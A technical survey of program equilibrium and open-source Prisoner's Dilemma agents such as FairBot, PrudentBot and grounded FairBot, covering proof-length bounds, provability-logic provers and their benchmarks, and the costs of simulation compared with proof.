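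In 1987 Pudlák published tighter bounds for proofs that may use an extra rule, which allows naming an object after proving that one exists.

| Kind of proof | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules, Peano Arithmetic | n^ε, for some ε > 0 | a polynomial in n |
| With the naming rule | a multiple of n/(lg n)² | a multiple of n, if the theory has finitely many axioms |

Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because induction supplies a separate one for each formula, so the linear upper bound doesn't cover it.

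It is not known whether S can prove Con(n) within about n symbols, where "about" allows only for terms that grow like powers of lg n. Constant factors therefore matter, since a proof of n/2 symbols would be short enough but one of 2n symbols would be too long. The bounds in the table don't settle the question, and even a linear upper bound for Peano Arithmetic would settle it only if the constant were small enough. Constant factors also depend on how a proof language counts symbols, so two reasonable systems could give different answers. No one has shown that the answer is the same for every large n.

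### FairBot against an opponent that cooperates by default

Duclaux and colleagues define a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD(k), the program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects:

```
def CupodTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent = CUPOD(k)"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The equals sign here means that the two source codes are identical. When this program meets FairBot(k), one of the two moves is easy to work out. FairBot(k) is not CUPOD(k), so there is no proof that they are identical. The search therefore fails for every k, and CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates.

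FairBot(k) cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates. S quickly proves that the two source codes differ, but this doesn't settle the opponent's move, which depends on what the opponent's search finds. To exclude a proof of the false sentence "opponent = CUPOD(k)", S has to exclude a contradiction of about the same length. Duclaux and colleagues made this precise in Lean. If FairBot(k) finds its proof, then S proves Con(n) in at most k symbols plus a constant multiple of (lg k)², where n falls short of k by at most a constant multiple of lg k. When k is a million symbols, lg k is about 20 and its square about 400, so there is very little slack.

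If the certificate fits within FairBot(k)'s search limit, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, FairBot(k) defects against a program that cooperates with it. FairBot(k) then earns 3 points, and the other program earns 0. FairBot is unexploitable, but it can still exploit a cooperative opponent if it can't prove that the opponent will cooperate.

The difficulty comes from how the opponent's test is written. A program that compared the two source codes character by character would make the same move against FairBot(k). The result of that comparison would have a short proof in S, and for large k both programs would cooperate. A programmer who wants other programs to be able to verify a default action can therefore avoid making that action depend on a failed proof search.

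### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues asked for a version of PrudentBot that halts. PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot. PrudentBot(k) cooperates if it proves in S that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, using at most k symbols for each proof. Duclaux and colleagues worked out its matches against fourteen programs, including itself. Eight of the outcomes hold for all large k regardless of the answer to the open question, and the other six depend on it.

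Among those six opponents, CIMCIC(k), for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. DIMDID(k) is the same program with the two actions swapped, so it defects if it finds a proof that its own defection would imply its opponent's. A third opponent, EBot, runs simulations instead of searching for proofs. It defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its moves.

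In the table, the first letter is PrudentBot's move.

| Opponent of PrudentBot(k) | Certificates do not fit | Certificates fit |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot(k) | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot(k) | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| EBot | D, C | C, C |
| CUPOD(k) | D, C | D, D |
| DIMDID(k) | D, C | D, D |
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |

If certificates don't fit, PrudentBot(k) defects against all fourteen programs, including itself. It fails to prove that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, because the proof would need a certificate for FairBot's search. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot and with itself. It does both if certificates fit, but it then stops exploiting CUPOD(k), because CUPOD(k) can prove that PrudentBot(k) defects.

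CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k) involves a certificate on each side. Critch and colleagues had excluded one outcome, in which CUPOD(k) defects and CIMCIC(k) cooperates. CUPOD(k) defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. Duclaux and colleagues tied each of the remaining three outcomes to what the programs can prove:

- If CIMCIC(k) proves that its cooperation would imply CUPOD(k)'s, both cooperate.
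- If it does not, and CUPOD(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects, both defect.
- If neither finds a proof, CUPOD(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects.

CUPOD(k) cooperates only when its search fails, and CIMCIC(k) defects only when its own search fails. For CUPOD(k) to defect, or for CIMCIC(k) to cooperate, it must therefore find a proof that the other's search will fail. Either proof would let S prove Con(n), for n just below k, in little more than k symbols. The match remains unsettled, but showing that S has no such proof of Con(n) would establish the third outcome, in which both searches fail, CUPOD(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects.

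### Matches that need no certificate

FairBot(k) against CUPOD(k) looks like another case of this kind, since each program's default action depends on a failed search. Critch and colleagues listed the match as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues later settled it using a symmetry between the two actions.

1. Exchange C and D everywhere in FairBot(k)'s source code, including in the sentence it tries to prove. The result is CUPOD(k).
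2. S treats the two actions alike. Its action axiom sets one of them to 0 and the other to 1 without specifying which. Exchanging C and D throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
3. If a program's search succeeds, so does the corresponding search after the exchange. Exchanging the actions in both players' code therefore reverses both of their moves.
4. Exchanging the actions in the match between FairBot(k) and CUPOD(k) gives the same match with the players' positions swapped. One player's move must therefore be the opposite of the other's.
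5. FairBot(k) never cooperates with a defector. The only possibility left is that FairBot(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

This result holds for every k. FairBot(k) defects even though CUPOD(k) cooperates, and it would have cooperated if it had found a proof of CUPOD(k)'s cooperation within k symbols, so no such proof exists. A certificate that CUPOD(k)'s search fails must therefore be longer than k symbols. This does not answer the question about Con(n), because CUPOD(k) searches for a proof of a true sentence, "FairBot(k) defects". S has no short refutation of that sentence to combine with such a proof into a contradiction, so Con(n) with n near k does not rule the proof out.

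The argument depends on how Duclaux and colleagues set up S. They stated the action axiom in both orders so that swapping C and D adds no symbols, and they chose names for programs that change correctly under the swap. In a system that fixed C as 0 and D as 1, swapping the symbols in a proof would not generally give a valid proof, and the outcome would need a different argument.

The bounded Löb theorem settles other matches by showing that a search succeeds. For example, DIMCID(k) defects against every program once k is large enough. It defects because its search finds a proof, so nobody has to prove that a search fails.

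### Larger budgets

One remedy is to give FairBot a larger budget K than its opponent's budget k. Against CupodTrollBot(k), FairBot(K) needs a budget large enough for a proof of roughly Con(k). Pudlák's upper bound guarantees that some power of k is enough, whereas ruling out the strings one at a time would need a budget exponential in k. A power of k can still be very large. If proving Con(k) took k² symbols, an opponent with a budget of a billion would require a proof of 10^18 symbols, which would fill a million one-terabyte disks.

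A larger budget can also change a match that equal budgets had settled. Suppose FairBot(K) plays CUPOD(k), and K is exponentially larger than k:

1. CUPOD(k) defects only if it proves, in k symbols, that FairBot(K) defects. This would amount to a certificate for a search with budget K, which by Friedman's lower bound is far longer than k. CUPOD(k) therefore cooperates.
2. S can prove that CUPOD(k)'s search fails by ruling out every string of up to k symbols, and this proof fits within K. FairBot(K) finds it and cooperates.

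Both now cooperate, where FairBot had defected at equal budgets. By the symmetry argument, giving CUPOD the much larger budget instead makes both defect.

Suppose that certifying a failed search takes twice that search's budget. Then PrudentBot(m) needs m to be at least 2n to show that PrudentBot(n) defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot(n) needs n to be at least 2m to show the same about PrudentBot(m). No positive budgets meet both conditions, because each agent would need a larger budget than the other. Raising one agent's budget also makes its failed searches take more computation for every other agent to certify.

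A designer can avoid this conflict by giving each PrudentBot two budgets, a small one for proving that the opponent cooperates with it and a much larger one for proving that the opponent defects against DefectBot. A PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because its small search fails, so the other PrudentBot's large budget only has to be enough to prove that this small search fails. Both agents can meet this condition at once.

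The two PrudentBots also need a short proof that the large search succeeds, because this is part of proving that the other cooperates. Pudlák's 1998 chapter shows that S can prove in about lg n symbols that a proof of Con(n) exists, although the proof itself has at least n^ε symbols. The argument within S is that if S is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if S is consistent, it can prove Con(n) by checking all the candidates. With a large enough second budget, the bounded Löb theorem should then imply that the two PrudentBots cooperate with each other, while both still exploit CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues analyse only the version with a single budget.

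The original PrudentBot used a stronger proof system, PA+1, for the test against DefectBot, and a bounded version can do the same. Pudlák notes that a theory that proves S consistent can prove any particular Con(n) in about lg n symbols, by substituting the digits of n into the general statement. If PrudentBot ran its second test in S plus the axiom that S is consistent, it would therefore need only a very short certificate for FairBot(k), instead of the 10^18 symbols in the earlier example.

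This works only if the agents accept the stronger system as sound, and it can make verification harder for agents that use S alone. If an opponent cooperates unless a search in the stronger system succeeds, a FairBot that uses S must prove that the search fails. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of such statements about T plus the axiom that T is consistent. Proving the conjecture would be very hard, since it would also prove that P and NP are different.

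### How much the open question changes in a population

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much the answer matters when many programs compete. Their main library has eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot(k), CUPOD(k), and four that decide by simulating how their opponent treats other programs. They assigned each match the outcome proved for large k instead of running proof searches. Mutual cooperation earned each program 2 points and mutual defection 0, while a defector facing a cooperator earned 3 and the cooperator lost 1.

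In this library, only FairBot(k) against EBot and FairBot(k) against DBot depend on failure certificates. DBot defects against programs that would cooperate with DefectBot and cooperates with all others. It cooperates with FairBot(k), but to prove this, FairBot(k) has to certify that its own search against DefectBot fails. In both pairings, the two programs cooperate if the certificate fits within the limit k. Otherwise, FairBot(k) defects against an opponent that cooperates.

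The simulations started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs. Programs met at random, and a program's share of the population grew when it earned more than the average. All 1,000 populations reached full mutual cooperation when certificates did not fit, compared with 959 when they did. The other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

Cooperation is slightly less common when FairBot can prove more, probably because FairBot's early growth is slower. When the certificate fits, FairBot earns 2 points from DBot and EBot instead of 3, and they earn 2 instead of losing 1. In a population made up almost entirely of defectors, FairBot spreads very slowly because it gains only when it meets another FairBot.

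The choice of programs affected the results by a similar amount. When certificates were assumed not to fit, adding CupodTrollBot(k) and a counterpart that defects only against FairBot(k) lowered the share of fully cooperative populations from 100% to 97.5%, but every population again reached full cooperation with the full library of twelve programs. For the eight-program library, the fully cooperative equilibria are the same whether or not certificates fit, and FairBot(k) is the only program that appears in all of them.

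## Are typical cases easier than the worst case?

The hardness results for provability logic and for proof search concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if every algorithm for it is slow on some inputs. These results leave open how common the slow inputs are, whether any agent would encounter one, and how large an input must be before the slowness matters. For example, a method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but it needs only about a thousand steps when n = 10,000.

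Claims that a problem is usually easy need just as much care, because they can mean that it is easy on average, on a large majority of inputs, or on every input of some restricted kind.

### Averages, majorities and parameters

An average-case claim gives the expected amount of computation over a stated distribution of inputs. One example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem is NP-complete, but Herbert Wilf showed in 1984 that simple trial and error visits only about 197 partial colourings on average, however many points the graph has. Wilf's distribution makes every graph on those points equally likely, and most such graphs have so many lines that the first dozen points already rule out every colouring. Sparse graphs can still be very hard, but they are too rare under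 this distribution to affect the average.

A generic-case claim covers a share of inputs that approaches 100% as the inputs grow, and it allows the algorithm to fail completely on the rest. In 2006, Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved such a claim about the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever halts. The programs they studied are Turing machines, simple computers with a table of instructions and a head that moves along a tape. No algorithm solves the problem for every program, but theirs solves it for almost all Turing machines when the tape has a left end and every table with n states is equally likely.

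As long as a random machine keeps entering new states, its head is equally likely to move left or right at each step. A random walk like this usually runs off the left end of the tape before any state repeats, which ends the computation. The algorithm runs the machine until the head leaves the tape or a state repeats, and gives up if a state repeats. The share of machines on which it gives up tends to zero as the number of states grows, but slowly. With 10,000 states, a state first repeats after roughly 100 steps, and by then about 8% of random walks are still on the tape. Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that no algorithm can decide halting on a set of machines if the share of machines outside the set shrinks exponentially fast.

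A fixed-parameter claim covers every input and involves no probabilities, but it limits the explosive growth in running time to a quantity that may be small in practice. In GL, the number of variables and the nesting depth of boxes together form such a quantity. If both are fixed, one finite collection of worlds contains a counterexample to every such formula that is not a theorem, and checking a formula against the collection takes time proportional to the formula's length. The size of the collection depends only on these two values, but it grows so quickly with depth that the method is useless unless they are very small.

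GL is still hard if we limit only how deeply boxes are nested. A box in GL applies to every world further down the tree, so formulas with boxes nested only two deep can already describe the branching trees that make the logic hard.

### How fast are provers for GL?

The HOL Light prover of Maggesi and Perini Brogi proved 56 basic lemmas in about 3.5 seconds. It also proved four better-known results in only a few seconds, including Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in its modal form, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. All these formulas are short, but HOL Light's general-purpose search methods, which have no special rules for GL, seem unable to prove most of them. When a formula is not a theorem, the prover gathers the information needed to build a counterexample.

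Maggesi and Perini Brogi describe their prover as a prototype that is "slightly naive" about efficiency. In the worst case it needs exponential memory, although polynomial memory is enough to decide GL. *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (Lyon and Taher, 2026) gives a polynomial-memory algorithm for a closely related method. A tree-hypersequent is a tree of simpler statements, each describing one possible world, and a search that keeps whole trees in memory can run out of space. The algorithm instead builds one branch at a time and discards it before starting the next.

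To save memory, the algorithm returns only yes or no and doesn't store a counterexample, which can be exponentially large. That answer may be enough for an agent that trusts its own computer, but the agent has no counterexample to send if it wants to convince another agent that a formula is not a theorem. The bound also applies only to memory, so a search that fits in a laptop's memory could still run for centuries.

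Small design choices greatly affect speed. In *Automated Proof Search in Gödel-Löb Provability Logic*, Goré and Kelly describe four versions of a GL prover they wrote. It used the tableau method, which tries to build a counterexample and accepts the formula if every attempt ends in a contradiction. The first version took the standard step of rewriting all formulas so that "not" appeared only in front of variables, but this made the prover run forever on some inputs. The second kept some formulas in their original form and always halted. The third added a different formula to each new world to try to reach contradictions sooner. On random formulas, it was slightly faster in some cases and far slower in many others. The fourth combined the two approaches and took about twice as long on formulas that the second and third had handled equally fast.

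*A Twitter Bot Based on A Tableau Solver for GL Logic*, a bachelor's thesis by van Gelder, reports the largest test of a GL prover. The program generated formulas in order of size, using two variables and ⊥, and checked more than a million of them in half an hour on an ordinary computer. It found 735,057 theorems, with a median time of about 0.0002 seconds. Nearly all took less than 0.025 seconds, and the slowest took about 0.2 seconds.

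These formulas were short, with most of the slower ones under 20 characters. The program also solved seven of a separate set of eight longer formulas in under half a second each. The eighth had more than 146 characters and many points where the search had to branch. It was a theorem, but the program had not proved it after more than half an hour. A median over a million short formulas does not show how long a formula like this can take.

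One of the seven solved formulas has the same form as a match between modal agents:

□(A ↔ (□(A ∨ □⊥) → □(A → □⊥))) → □(A ↔ (□□□⊥ → □□⊥)).

It is an instance of the fixed point theorem for GL, which Barasz and colleagues use to settle matches. The prover took 0.29 seconds on it, longer than on any of the other six.

No published benchmark appears to consist of agents' matches. Such a benchmark would test something different from existing ones, because provers use most of their computation on branching and the chain of worlds that settles a match does not branch.

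### Benchmarks for related logics

Researchers have tested provers for K, the basic modal logic without Löb's axiom, much more thoroughly. *Modal CEGAR-tableaux with RECAR and resolution-based SAT-shortcuts* (Goré and Kikkert, 2026) uses three standard sets of K formulas. One, from an older software package called the Logics Workbench, contains families of formulas that grow in regular steps. The other two translate problems about clauses and about quantified true-or-false statements into modal logic.

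The last of these sets, MQBF, has 617 satisfiable formulas and 399 unsatisfiable ones. A formula is satisfiable if it holds at some world of some collection, and it is a theorem if its negation is unsatisfiable. Goré and Kikkert's prover, CEGARBox++, solved every unsatisfiable formula but ran out of time on many satisfiable ones. It shows that a formula is satisfiable by building such a collection world by world, and some of these collections have exponentially many worlds. Another prover, KSP, solved all the satisfiable formulas but did poorly on the unsatisfiable ones. It doesn't build a collection. Instead, it derives consequences until nothing new follows, and if it has found no contradiction by then, the formula is satisfiable.

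Goré and Kikkert combined the two provers, using KSP to identify parts of the search that CEGARBox++ could skip, and solved all but one of the 1,016 formulas. Much of the apparent difficulty therefore came from the methods rather than the formulas. As far as anyone knows, the combined prover still takes exponential time in the worst case, but this set contains hardly any such cases.

A formula counts as solved in such tests only if the prover finishes within a short time limit. Earlier tests of these provers allowed 32 seconds per formula, and *Efficient Decision Procedures for RNmatrix Semantics* (2026) allowed two minutes in a comparison of three provers for the logic S4. Two agents that can spend a day on a valuable deal could try formulas that the provers didn't solve within these limits.

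The way a problem is written can also make it harder to solve. Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2026), in *Growing HOLMS*, extended the HOL Light prover to Grzegorczyk logic by translating its formulas into GL. The translation copies everything under each box, so a formula with 20 nested boxes grows to more than a million symbols. Grzegorczyk logic is no harder than GL in the worst case, and the growth comes entirely from the translation. Agents that substitute their opponent's definition into their own can cause the same kind of growth.

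### Random formulas can be hard

The difficulty of a random formula depends on how tightly its conditions constrain the variables. In 3-SAT, the standard example, each condition is a clause offering three alternatives, such as "x or not y or z", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. Researchers usually generate random formulas by fixing the number of variables and clauses, then picking each clause at random from all possible clauses.

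A random formula almost always has a solution when it has few clauses per variable, and almost never does when it has many. The change happens abruptly at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and becomes sharper as the number of variables grows. With 1,000 variables, 4,000 clauses almost certainly have a solution and 4,600 almost certainly have none. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque reported experiments in which a standard solver took longest near this point. It was faster far below the point, where solutions are plentiful, and far above it, where contradictions appear after fewer guesses.

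Typical random formulas above the critical density are easier by comparison, but still exponentially hard for Resolution. In *Many Hard Examples for Resolution* (1988), Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi studied random formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable, such as six. As the number of variables n grows, the probability tends to 1 that such a formula has no solution and that every Resolution refutation of it has at least (1 + ε)^n lines, where ε is a positive number that depends on the density. If ε were 0.05, a formula with 1,000 variables would need more than 10^21 lines.

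A refutation of this kind shows that a search for a solution fails, so it serves as a failure certificate. The 1988 theorem covers only Resolution, though random formulas may well remain hard in stronger proof systems. Nobody has proved a similar bound for the ordinary textbook proof systems of propositional logic, and Peano Arithmetic is far more powerful than those.

Random modal formulas behave in a broadly similar way. A typical generator for the modal logic K lets the user set the number of variables, the number and length of the clauses, the nesting depth, and the chance that an item in a clause has a box. As the number of clauses rises, the formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, and those near the transition tend to be hardest for provers.

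The results depend heavily on how the test formulas are generated. In *A New General Method to Generate Random Modal Formulae*, Patel-Schneider and Sebastiani (2011) judged none of the earlier generators very satisfactory. Some produced many formulas with trivial contradictions, so a prover could score well without doing much modal reasoning. Their method corrects the best-known generator and can in principle produce any modal formula. But it still has to make some formulas more likely than others, and the settings that make formulas challenging for provers may not produce formulas like those an agent would meet.

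### Almost all collections of worlds

Verbrugge (2021), in *Zero-one laws for provability logic*, instead kept the formula fixed and chose the worlds at random, giving equal probability to every collection of n worlds that GL allows. As n grows, the probability that a given formula holds throughout the collection tends to either 0 or 1. This is true whether the variables have random truth values at each world or the formula has to hold for every choice of truth values.

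Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete. Finding which limit applies is easier if NP is smaller than PSPACE, as most complexity theorists believe. With random truth values and a fixed set of variables, finding the limit takes polynomial time. If the formula has to hold for every choice of truth values, deciding whether the limit is 0 is NP-complete.

The reason is that almost all large ordered structures have exactly three layers, with about a quarter of the worlds at the bottom, half in the middle and a quarter at the top. Daniel Kleitman and Bruce Rothschild proved this. No world in such a structure has a height above 2, so an algorithm has very few shapes to consider.

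This simplification can give the wrong answer for agents. A match depends on what happens arbitrarily far up the chain of worlds, but almost no random collection goes beyond height 2. For example, □□□⊥ holds at heights 0, 1 and 2, so it holds throughout almost every large random collection, but it is false as a statement about arithmetic.

The same thing happens in an actual match, between PrudentBot and the agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates at worlds 0 to 3 and defects from world 4 onwards, so its true move is to defect. But the statement "this agent cooperates with PrudentBot" holds throughout almost every random collection, so an algorithm that relied on the zero-one law would predict the wrong move, even though evaluating five worlds by hand gives the right one.

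### Agents' code is not random

None of these distributions resembles the agents people write for a purpose. Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm succeeds on machines that run off the tape before repeating a state. Any program that goes round a loop repeats a state, so this excludes practically every useful program. Uniform distributions over clauses or over collections of worlds are no closer to the agents people write.

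For the large group of opponents that decide quickly, though, we don't need a distribution. Suppose an opponent decides what to do against FairBot(k) in t steps. A list of those steps, with a check that each one follows the rules of the programming language, is a proof of the opponent's move. Its length is at most polynomial in t. If it fits within k symbols, FairBot can produce it by running the opponent, and can try it before searching for other proofs. This proof exists however complicated the opponent's code is, so the hardness of proof search matters little for these opponents.

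The structure of the opponent's code matters when the opponent runs a proof search of its own. A list of the opponent's steps is then as long as the search, so FairBot instead has to use the code's structure to find a short proof that the opponent cooperates if a suitable proof exists. A programmer can make this structure obvious or hide it among thousands of lines that interact in confusing ways.

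Verification is easiest when agents share a template, because one stored proof can then be reused for many of them. The modal agents studied so far are also simple. Matches among FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot settle by world 2, and their definitions nest boxes only one or two deep when written out in full. A verifier that handles a few common designs could therefore cover most of a population, even if the general problem is intractable.

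Whether authors will choose such designs depends on what they gain. The table gives the points an agent earns against FairBot(k), which defects by default, and CUPOD(k), which cooperates by default.

| The agent's move, and whether the other program can prove it | Against FairBot(k) | Against CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, provably | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates, but not provably | 0 | 2 |
| Defects, provably | 1 | 1 |
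| Defects, but not provably | 1 | 3 |

Against FairBot, an author who wants to cooperate gains two points by making that cooperation provable, while one who wants to defect gains nothing by hiding it. If FairBot finds the proof with probability q, an agent that always cooperates can expect 2q points, compared with 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better only if q is more than one half. A second FairBot runs less risk because it also defects when it finds no proof, so it never scores 0.

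CUPOD reverses the incentive, because a defector earns three points against it if the defection is unprovable and only one if it is provable. FairBot(k) benefits from this when it plays CUPOD(k). The pressure towards legible code that Critch and colleagues describe therefore comes from programs that defect by default, and obscure code scores higher in a population where most programs cooperate by default.

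### When an adversary chooses the problem

A typical-case guarantee holds only if inputs come from the distribution it assumes. An author who wants to defeat a verifier can search for inputs on which it fails, and in an open-source game the author can also read the verifier's code. Suppose a prover solves 99% of the problems that agents usually pose. An author could write 1,000 versions of a program, run a copy of the prover on each, and expect about ten failures if the versions are like the usual problems. The author can then submit one of the failures, which the prover will not solve despite its 99% success rate on the usual problems.

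The author's gain again depends on the default action. No opponent can exploit FairBot, however that opponent was chosen, so an obscure one can waste FairBot's time and prevent cooperation but cannot earn 3 points from it. CUPOD lacks this protection. A designer who expects hostile opponents therefore has good reason to make defection the default, although the agent will then fail to cooperate with some honest agents whose code is hard to follow.

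The successes of GL provers are also weak evidence that a proof will fit an agent's budget. □ is a single symbol in GL, but in arithmetic it stands for a complete definition of what counts as a proof, so a step that takes one line in GL may take many pages in S.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, encountered this difference when they checked Gödel's theorems in the proof assistant Lean. The HOL Light prover proves the modal form of the second incompleteness theorem in seconds. To establish the theorem itself, Saitou and Noguchi had to show that arithmetic can prove the basic facts about its own proofs. They called writing out those proofs in the formal system "hardly practical" and instead used Gödel's completeness theorem to show that the proofs exist. Duclaux and colleagues used the same method, which leaves the length of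 the proofs unknown.

Proof lengths can also multiply when confirmations are nested. GL proves □φ → □□φ, and a prover can use this step repeatedly with almost no computation. In S, each use means confirming an earlier proof. If confirmation makes a proof ten times as long, confirming a proof of 1,000 symbols takes 10,000 symbols, and confirming the confirmation takes 100,000. Under the degree-16 bound of Duclaux and colleagues, the same two steps could take up to 10^48 and then 10^768 symbols. A GL prover would be equally fast in both cases.

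## Are there cheaper routes to the same cooperation?

Two FairBots need a proof that includes S's confirmation of another proof, and nobody knows how long that proof is. Agents can avoid proofs by running each other's code, look for a statement that is easier to prove, or accept a probability instead of certainty.

### Running the opponent

A program that simply runs its opponent and copies the answer never finishes against its own copy, because each run starts another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke this loop with a random choice. The resulting program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it:

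```
def GroundedFairBot(eps)(opponent):
    if random() < eps:
        return C
    else:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot(eps))
```

When two copies meet, each run has probability ε of returning C without starting another. All the earlier runs then copy that C, so both players always cooperate. Each player works through a separate chain, which averages 1/ε runs. With ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs, the player's own and 19 simulated ones, and about 0.6% of chains are longer than 100 runs.

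Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. When the program cooperates outright, it is doing what tit for tat does in the first round. Other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move become programs in the same way.

With the payoffs used earlier, a permanent defector earns 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. A cooperator earns 2, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most 1/2. Cooperating only some of the time doesn't help either, because an opponent that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p on average, which is highest at p = 1 when ε is below 1/2. Two copies are therefore in program equilibrium.

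| ε | Average runs when two copies meet | What a permanent defector earns | What the bot earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes cooperates with a defector. A smaller ε makes this rarer but lengthens the chain of runs.

A slow opponent makes the chain slow. Suppose the opponent is also a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05, but computes for an hour before making its random choice. The average chain includes about ten of its runs, so the answer takes about ten hours. If the opponent never halts, a simulation of it will never halt either.

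In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) suggested that these repeated runs were wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, especially for small ε, and proposed a compiler that recognises when two grounded FairBots meet and returns C without running the chain. This shortcut would work only for code patterns the compiler can recognise.

### More than two players

In a three-player game, a program that simulates both of the others makes two calls, while the two-player version makes one. With ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the runs multiply faster than they end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the probability that the program ever finishes is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

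A two-player program that tries to exploit CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, can have the same problem. It has to find out how its opponent responds to both cooperation and defection, so each run starts two simulations, which again produces a growing tree.

A single simulation is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone one point and each defector keeps two. They show that programs can sustain cooperation for ε up to 1/3 by simulating one other player, chosen at random, and copying its move. This works because defecting punishes everyone at once. In games where punishment has to target the player who defected, one simulation can be misleading, because a player who defects in it may only be punishing someone else.

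Cooper and colleagues let a program simulate everyone by having it set its depth first. Each program receives a list of random numbers, and its "time step" is how many of them come before the first one below ε. At step 0 it acts immediately. At any later step it runs all the programs, including itself, at every earlier step, by giving them the same list with some of the initial numbers removed. It then chooses its move based on the whole simulated history. The process ends because each simulation is at an earlier step than the program that started it.

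Many of these simulations are duplicates. With three programs, a run at step T leads to 4^T runs in total, counting itself. At step 19, the average for ε = 0.05, that is about 275 billion runs, but only 57 of the simulations are distinct (three programs at 19 earlier steps). A program that stores and reuses results has an expected running time polynomial in 1/ε, provided it can quickly choose its move from the history. A program that doesn't store them has an infinite expected running time for small ε, even though it finishes with probability 1.

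### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Whether the programs share their random numbers affects how close simulation comes to the full range of outcomes that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing source code.

If all the programs read the same list, they are always at the same time step, and their simulations reproduce a repeated game in which every player remembers the full history. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain every achievable combination of payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than the others could limit that player to. This includes combinations that require players to coordinate their random choices.

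If each program has its own list, some of these outcomes are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Simulation cannot sustain full cooperation here:

1. Let t be the latest time step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4. Suppose that pirate 1 defects at step t and every later step.
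2. If the others respond by defecting too, pirate 1 still gets 14 at least three-quarters of the time. This averages at least 10.5, so it beats cooperating. The others must therefore hire lawyers, which works only if both do so.
3. Pirate 2 can see the defection only from step t + 1 onwards. Getting away with it gains pirate 1 four gold pieces, while the lawyers cost pirate 1 only one. To deter pirate 1, pirate 2 must therefore reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
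4. Pirate 2 could likewise defect from step t + 1 onwards. To deter this, pirate 1 would have to reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, but t was the latest step for which that was true.

The argument applies to any program that uses the others' code only by running it, as long as no program runs forever to punish another. Sharing random numbers solves the problem because both punishers then detect the defection together.

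Players don't need shared random numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, because each player's score is the sum of separate contributions from the two moves. Cooper and colleagues show that in games like this, private random numbers can sustain any payoffs players can achieve by randomising independently, as long as each player again gets strictly more than the others could limit that player to.

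### When is simulation cheaper than proof?

Critch and colleagues report Oesterheld's argument that simulating an opponent needs less computation than proving something about it. Cooper and colleagues add that simulation works on programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks. Critch and colleagues suggest in reply trying the known proof first, which ends the search almost immediately. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, likewise argues that written arguments are more efficient than nested simulations because an argument can refer to itself without an endless chain of calls.

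Whether checking a proof or simulating the opponent takes fewer steps depends on the opponent and on whether a proof is already available. Checking a proof of L symbols takes roughly L steps. If each run of a program takes t steps, two grounded FairBots need about t/ε steps each. With ε = 0.05 and a proof of 30 million symbols, checking the proof takes fewer steps only if each run takes more than 1.5 million. A simple grounded FairBot's runs are far shorter than that, so simulation takes fewer steps. Checking a proof takes fewer if the opponent does a long computation before acting and someone has supplied a proof that avoids repeating it. A smaller ε also favours proof.

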